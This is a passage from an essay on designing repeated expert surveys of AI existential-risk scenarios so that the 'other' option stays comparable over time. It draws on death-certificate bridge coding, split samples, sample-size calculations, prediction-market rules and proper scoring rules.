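If "other" means "not on this list", its meaning changes whenever the list changes. Surveys can avoid this by carrying the first list forward word for word and putting its date in the option, as in "not among these scenarios as described in August 2020". The option then always covers the same set of catastrophes. For example, papers published in 2025 may change how likely people think gradual disempowerment is, but they can't change whether it falls under the 2020 descriptions.

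The total can be compared between waves because it always measures the probability of the same event, but what each of the three parts covers can change. A researcher who had never thought of gradual disempowerment in 2020 could have covered it only in the probability she assigned to unforeseen scenarios, and by 2026 she may count it as known but unlisted. Changes in the parts therefore show how much more or less of the event people can describe.

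A fixed event also lets researchers check whether a respondent is consistent. Under Awareness Reflection, her answer today should match the answer she expects, on average, to give next time. Researchers can ask her what probability she expects to give for the same dated list in two years. If she gives 20% today and expects to give 30% then, she probably ought to give more today.

The descriptions in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* refer readers to longer texts, such as Bostrom's book. A team that reuses the descriptions to keep its list fixed should save copies of those texts and say whether they are part of the definition. I would not count them as part of it, because most respondents won't reread them. The team also has to keep the exclusions, because without the clause that removes certain wars from "misuse", a single catastrophe would fit two entries.

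The team will also need a public record of its rulings on borderline cases, such as whether gradual disempowerment counts as part 1 of "What failure looks like". According to its *FAQ*, the forecasting site Metaculus strongly discourages changing a question once forecasting has begun, and typically notes any change in the question and the comments. When a data source substantially changes its method, Metaculus generally settles the question by the old method if figures are still available.

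Even if a new survey reused the 2020 list, its results could be compared only loosely with the original ones, because the instructions would differ. An exact comparison would require giving some respondents the old questionnaire without correcting its flaws. This is possible because the designers published a copy.

### How death statistics survive a new list of causes

Health statisticians have had this problem for decades. Countries sort deaths using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), and each revision moves some deaths from one category to another. A disease can then seem to spread or retreat when only the classification has changed. To measure this effect, statisticians code a single year's deaths under both revisions, a method called bridge coding, as CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation* explains. *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*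 (Anderson, Miniño and colleagues, 2001) gives preliminary results for the United States' move from the ninth revision to the tenth, based on a large share of the death certificates filed in 1996.

For each cause, bridge coding produces a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new list / deaths assigned to it under the old list.

The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives the example of septicemia, an infection of the blood, with a ratio of 1.19. Wisconsin recorded 317 deaths from it in 1998 under the old revision. Multiplying 317 by 1.19 gives 377, the number to compare with 1999. Using 317 instead would make about 60 reclassified deaths look like a worsening of the disease.

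A newly named AI scenario is more like COVID-19, which had no category before the pandemic. *COVID-19 as cause of death* describes a Dutch bridge-coding study that processed the same death certificates by two methods to see what the new codes and rules had changed. The World Health Organization had told coders not to attribute a COVID-19 death to another disease, such as cancer, even if that disease might have made the infection worse. Rules like this partly determine how many deaths move from the old categories to the new one, just as the rule for mixtures affects the size of "other".

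A ratio that is right for one population can be wrong for another. The CDC, the US public health agency, warns against applying the national ratios to individual age, race or sex groups, because causes of death differ between groups. *Cause-specific mortality time series analysis* adds that ratios vary between countries, so one country probably can't use another's. A survey team should likewise expect different ratios for technical and governance researchers, because they worry about different scenarios.

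A survey respondent's answer depends partly on the list she is shown, whereas the text of a death certificate is the same whichever list the coder uses. Coding the same material twice is therefore not enough for a survey, which needs three further precautions.

The most important step is to randomly assign half of the second wave's respondents to the old list and half to the new one. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the halves is the effect of changing the list. The difference between the old-list half and the first wave is the change in opinion, provided that similar people answered both times.

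Answers are more likely to be comparable over time if the team interviews the same people again. Respondents should give a new answer before the survey shows them their earlier one and asks what changed. Metaculus lets forecasters "reaffirm" a prediction, which separates people who still hold a view from people who haven't looked at the question for a year. By default, it withdraws a forecast that its owner hasn't updated or reaffirmed within a tenth of the question's lifetime. A survey should be at least as strict and never carry forward an old answer for someone who doesn't reply. It also needs new recruits in each wave, because some of the original respondents will drop out and the field will hire new people.

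Finally, coders should assign every free-text description from both waves to both lists, without knowing which wave or half of the sample it came from. This is bridge coding in the original sense, because respondents wrote the descriptions before seeing any list. The coding shows which scenarios moved from "other" to a named entry on the new list, while the split sample shows how respondents use the two lists. Suppose coders can assign half of the descriptions that fit nothing on the old list to an entry on the new one, but the probability left for "other" hardly differs between the two halves of the sample. Then most of the points given to the extra entries probably came from the older scenarios.

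### An invented example with two waves

Suppose 150 researchers take part in 2027 and all see an old list of five scenarios. In 2029 another 150 take part. Half see the old list, and half see a new one that adds gradual disempowerment, polycrisis and accumulative catastrophe. The mean answers are:

| | 2027, old list | 2029, old list | 2029, new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known but unlisted | 9 | 14 | 4 |
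| Ill-fitting | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Unforeseen | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Total residual | 20 | 26 | 14 |

The residual rose from 20 to 26 on the unchanged list, as the middle column shows, and the new list then lowered it to 14. A team that had simply replaced its list would have only the first and last columns. It would report a fall from 20 to 14 and might wrongly conclude that the field was closing in on a complete list.

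Five of the six points came from scenarios that respondents could describe. They had become more worried about dangers that researchers had written up since the old list was made, but hardly more worried about unforeseen ones.

To continue the series with the new list, the team can divide the new list's residual by the old list's, which gives a comparability ratio of 14/26, or 0.54. Multiplying the 2027 residual of 20 by this ratio gives 10.8. The corrected rise from 10.8 to 14 is 30%, the same as the rise from 20 to 26 on the old list. Correcting each part of the residual by its own ratio gives 11.6 for 2027 instead, because most of the points removed by the new list came from the known scenarios, which made up a smaller share of the residual in 2027. The team should choose one method before it sees the results.

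In this example the unforeseen part is 7 on both lists, but in practice it might differ. If a longer list persuades people that AI can go wrong in many ways, as Eva and Brooks's account suggests, respondents given the new list would leave more for the unforeseen than those given the old one, and only the split sample would show the difference.

If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 20 points and different people answer each time, the 95% interval for the 6-point rise runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points. The interval for the misleading 6-point fall is equally wide, so both changes would be statistically significant. Significance tests account for chance differences between samples, but not for a change in the question.

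### How many people it takes

A standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption, but a reasonable one given the 2020 results. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives spreads for the six options that would imply standard deviations of roughly 11 to 23 points if the answers had followed a bell curve. The upper end of that range is the safer guess because "Other" had the highest mean and real answers usually have a long upper tail.

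For two groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the smallest change that a survey can reliably detect is

smallest detectable change = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂).

"Reliably" here means that a real change of this size would produce a statistically significant result 80% of the time, using a test that gives a false positive 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which corresponds to the 5% false positive rate, and 0.84, which corresponds to the 80% power.

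| Comparison | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|
| Two waves of 75, different people, same list | 9.1 points |
| Two waves of 128, different people, same list | 7.0 points |
| A first wave of 75 against 38 people with the old list in the second | 11.2 points |
| 38 people with the old list against 37 with the new list | 12.9 points |
| 50 people interviewed twice with the same list | 7.1 points |

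With two surveys the size of the 2020 one, the mean residual would have to fall from 25% to about 16% for the team to detect the change reliably. Detecting a 7-point change takes about 128 respondents per wave. At the 2020 response rate of 56%, that means inviting about 230 researchers per wave, compared with 135 in 2020. If only half of the second wave gets the old list, that wave needs about 256 respondents so that 128 answer using the old list.

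Interviewing the same people again is the cheapest improvement. The last row assumes a correlation of 0.6 between each person's two answers, meaning that people who left a lot for "other" the first time mostly do so again. Fifty people interviewed twice then provide about as much information as 256 who each answer once. With a correlation of 0.3, the smallest detectable change would be 9.4 points, so the team should check the correlation before relying on this.

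Changes are harder to detect with medians than with means. If answers follow a bell curve, the median's standard error is about 25% larger than the mean's, so two waves of 75 respondents could detect only changes of about 11 points or more. Respondents also favour round numbers, so a median might stay at 20% while many people revise their views, then jump to 25% because of one more reply. The team should publish both the mean and the median but base its test on the mean.

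Changes in the unforeseen part are even harder to detect. If its mean is 6 points and its standard deviation is 10, two waves of 75 respondents each can reliably detect a change of 4.6 points. The survey could therefore detect that worry about surprises had nearly disappeared, with the mean down to 1.4, but would probably miss a fall by half, to 3.

### What forecasting sites do with "Other"

Betting and forecasting sites have to deal with new answers after people have already staked money or reputation, such as when an unexpected candidate enters an election. The sites use different rules for this, and survey designers can learn from the differences.

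On Polymarket, a prediction market, "Other" covers fewer outcomes as new ones are named. Polymarket's *Negative Risk Markets* describes events that open with some named outcomes, some reserved slots such as "Person A", and an explicit "Other". When a new candidate appears, the site assigns them one of the slots, and "Other" no longer covers them. Someone who bought "Other" because she expected a late entrant could be right and still lose the bet, so Polymarket advises people not to trade "Other" directly. Comparing the raw residuals of two surveys with different lists has the same problem, because "Other" covers different scenarios in each.

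Manifold, a prediction market with its own currency, handled this better in an older version of its code, which preserved the meaning of existing bets on "Other" when users added answers. In *create-answer-cpmm.ts*, the file that adds new answers, a person who holds shares in "Other" automatically receives the same number of shares in any answer split out of it. Suppose a market lists A, B and "Other", and a trader holds 100 shares in "Other". If another user adds C, the trader then holds 100 shares in C and 100 in "Other", and is paid if either wins. A trader who had bet against "Other" receives shares in A and B, but none in C.

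This contract is a dated catch-all. A survey team can do the same by adding a respondent's points for C to her points for "other" to get her residual on the old list, but it still needs the split sample because the new list influences her answers. The code also cancels any standing offers to trade "Other" at a set price, since the people who made them had priced a larger category and might not offer the same price for a smaller one.

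Many Manifold markets leave readers to judge whether the leftover option still means the same thing. *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* lists Yudkowsky's explanations for how things might turn out well, plus a catch-all for "something wonderful" that none of the other options describes well. The catch-all comes with a warning that its meaning may change if someone adds other options. It traded at 16% at one time and 8% at another. The difference may reflect only a few people's trades, since one trader reported moving a different option from 1% to 8% alone.

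Metaculus, where people submit probabilities instead of placing bets, requires the options in a multiple-choice question to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility, but it allows options to be added or removed later. Its question about the five futures described by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, which range from AI fizzling out to human extinction, has no "other" option. The five forecasts must total 100%, so nobody can assign any probability to a sixth kind of future. Manifold's *Which AI future will we get?* uses the same five, and if none of them applies, the closest one wins. A survey could adopt this clear rule, but it would hide the cases that a catch-all is meant to count.

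Sites that let users write the answers show why a survey needs an editor. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) describes a market on why OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman. Users added near-duplicates such as "for being dishonest" and "for being manipulative", and at first the prices were uninformative. In the version of Yudkowsky's Manifold market that accepts answers from users, one of the leading options, at 14%, was that Yudkowsky "finally listens to Krantz", another user. Survey respondents should be free to propose scenarios, but someone should merge the duplicates before the next wave sees them.

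Surveys can also avoid showing respondents earlier results. Metaculus hides the community's forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first few answers don't sway the rest. Respondents in a second wave will often know that the last median was 20%. The survey team can't prevent that, but it can leave the figure out of the invitation and ask at the end whether respondents remembered it.

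### A forecast that someone can score

A survey can pair its "other scenarios" option with a related question that can be checked within a few years, such as "What share of the AI catastrophe scenarios in a 2029 review will be absent from this list?" Researchers can't count on checking the probability respondents give to "other scenarios" itself, because that question applies only if an AI catastrophe happens, and the catastrophe might leave no one to check the answers.

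The team has to name the review in advance or commission one. It also has to say what counts as a scenario, perhaps anything with its own heading and at least a paragraph of description. A panel then decides which of the review's scenarios are missing from the survey's list. For especially important questions, Metaculus names a panel in advance, called a Resolution Council, to decide the outcome. The panelists and the people who write the review should not be respondents, because someone who had predicted many new scenarios could improve her score by inventing a few.

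Suppose the review contains 12 scenarios and 5 are absent from the list, a share of 42%. An obvious way to score a forecast is to treat each scenario as a yes-or-no question and give the forecaster the probability she put on the right answer. Someone who had expected 42% would average 0.51 by saying so, but 0.58 by answering 0%, because most of the scenarios were on the list. The rule rewards her for hiding her opinion. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* makes the same point with a die and recommends "proper" rules, under which people do best on average by stating what they believe. One of these is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Zero is a perfect score, and lower numbers are worse:

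| Forecast of the absent share | Average log score when 5 of 12 are absent |
|---|---|
| 0% | Minus infinity |
| 5% | −1.28 |
| 20% | −0.80 |
| 40% | −0.68 |
| 70% | −0.85 |

A respondent who is sure the list is complete receives an unlimited penalty if even one new scenario appears, so the team may want to restrict forecasts to between 1% and 99%.

One review is weak evidence of anyone's skill, because a single fashionable topic could account for most of the new scenarios in it. Metaculus cautions that scores on individual questions are not very informative. To judge skill, the team would need several reviews, or the same question asked in several survey waves.

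A good score would show that someone can predict what researchers will write about, which is different from predicting what will go wrong. The question, like a Good–Turing estimate, concerns a sample of ideas. A respondent can expect 60% of the 2029 scenarios to be new and leave only 3% for "other" without contradicting herself, if she thinks the new ones will be far-fetched. The scores could still help in interpreting the answers for "other". If people who leave a lot for "other" are no better than the rest at predicting new scenarios, there would be less reason to think their answers reflect special insight into what the field has missed.

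Questions about real events would be closer to the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a method called conditional trees to find questions that experts consider good indicators of catastrophic risk from AI, and Manifold has reposted some of the results for its users. Survey respondents could similarly forecast how many of the ten most harmful AI incidents before 2029 will not be smaller versions of any listed scenario. Small disasters may not resemble large ones, but these forecasts could be checked against actual incidents.

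### What the extra questions cost

The full design requires the same six numbers as the 2020 scenario question, three more to divide the catch-all, two for a range, and up to three written descriptions, which is a lot to ask of busy researchers. Rethink Priorities ran its open question as a separate poll because written answers take too much time and money in its large regular survey. With 75 respondents, money is less of a concern than losing people. Some will give up halfway, and a long first wave will also reduce the number who return for the second. The team can shorten the survey by skipping the second screen for anyone who assigns zero to "other" and by asking only a random half for the forecast about 2029.

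A survey that asks experts to describe unpublished catastrophes in free text may receive a usable idea for causing one. The instructions should ask for the kind of event and its consequences, but not for methods, materials or targets. Someone with the right training should read the answers before they go to coders or to an outside company's language model, and the team should publish categories instead of full descriptions. These precautions make the coding somewhat less exact, since coders can't always categorize a vague description, but I think the lower risk justifies that.

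Privacy also conflicts with comparison. The 2020 designers promised to keep the raw results to themselves, which was sensible in a field where colleagues might recognise one another's favourite scenario. But to code old descriptions under a new list, somebody has to read them years later, possibly after the original team has left. The team should ask respondents at the start whether they agree to this, and should store their names separately from their descriptions.

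The most serious objection is that finer questions produce false precision. Respondents in 2020 had little confidence in their undivided answers, and they would have had even less reason to trust a division into 9, 5 and 6. Readers may also mistake the extra figures for extra knowledge.

The team can test how stable the answers are by asking a few dozen respondents the same questions again after a month. If the points they give to unforeseen scenarios typically shift by 5 when nothing relevant has happened, a difference of 2 between two people is too small to interpret. The averages could still be useful, since random shifts in opposite directions largely cancel out. If the division is too unstable even for averages, the second screen can instead ask which of the three parts is the largest. Most people who can't choose between 5 and 8 points for unforeseen scenarios should still know whether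 they had a particular scenario in mind.
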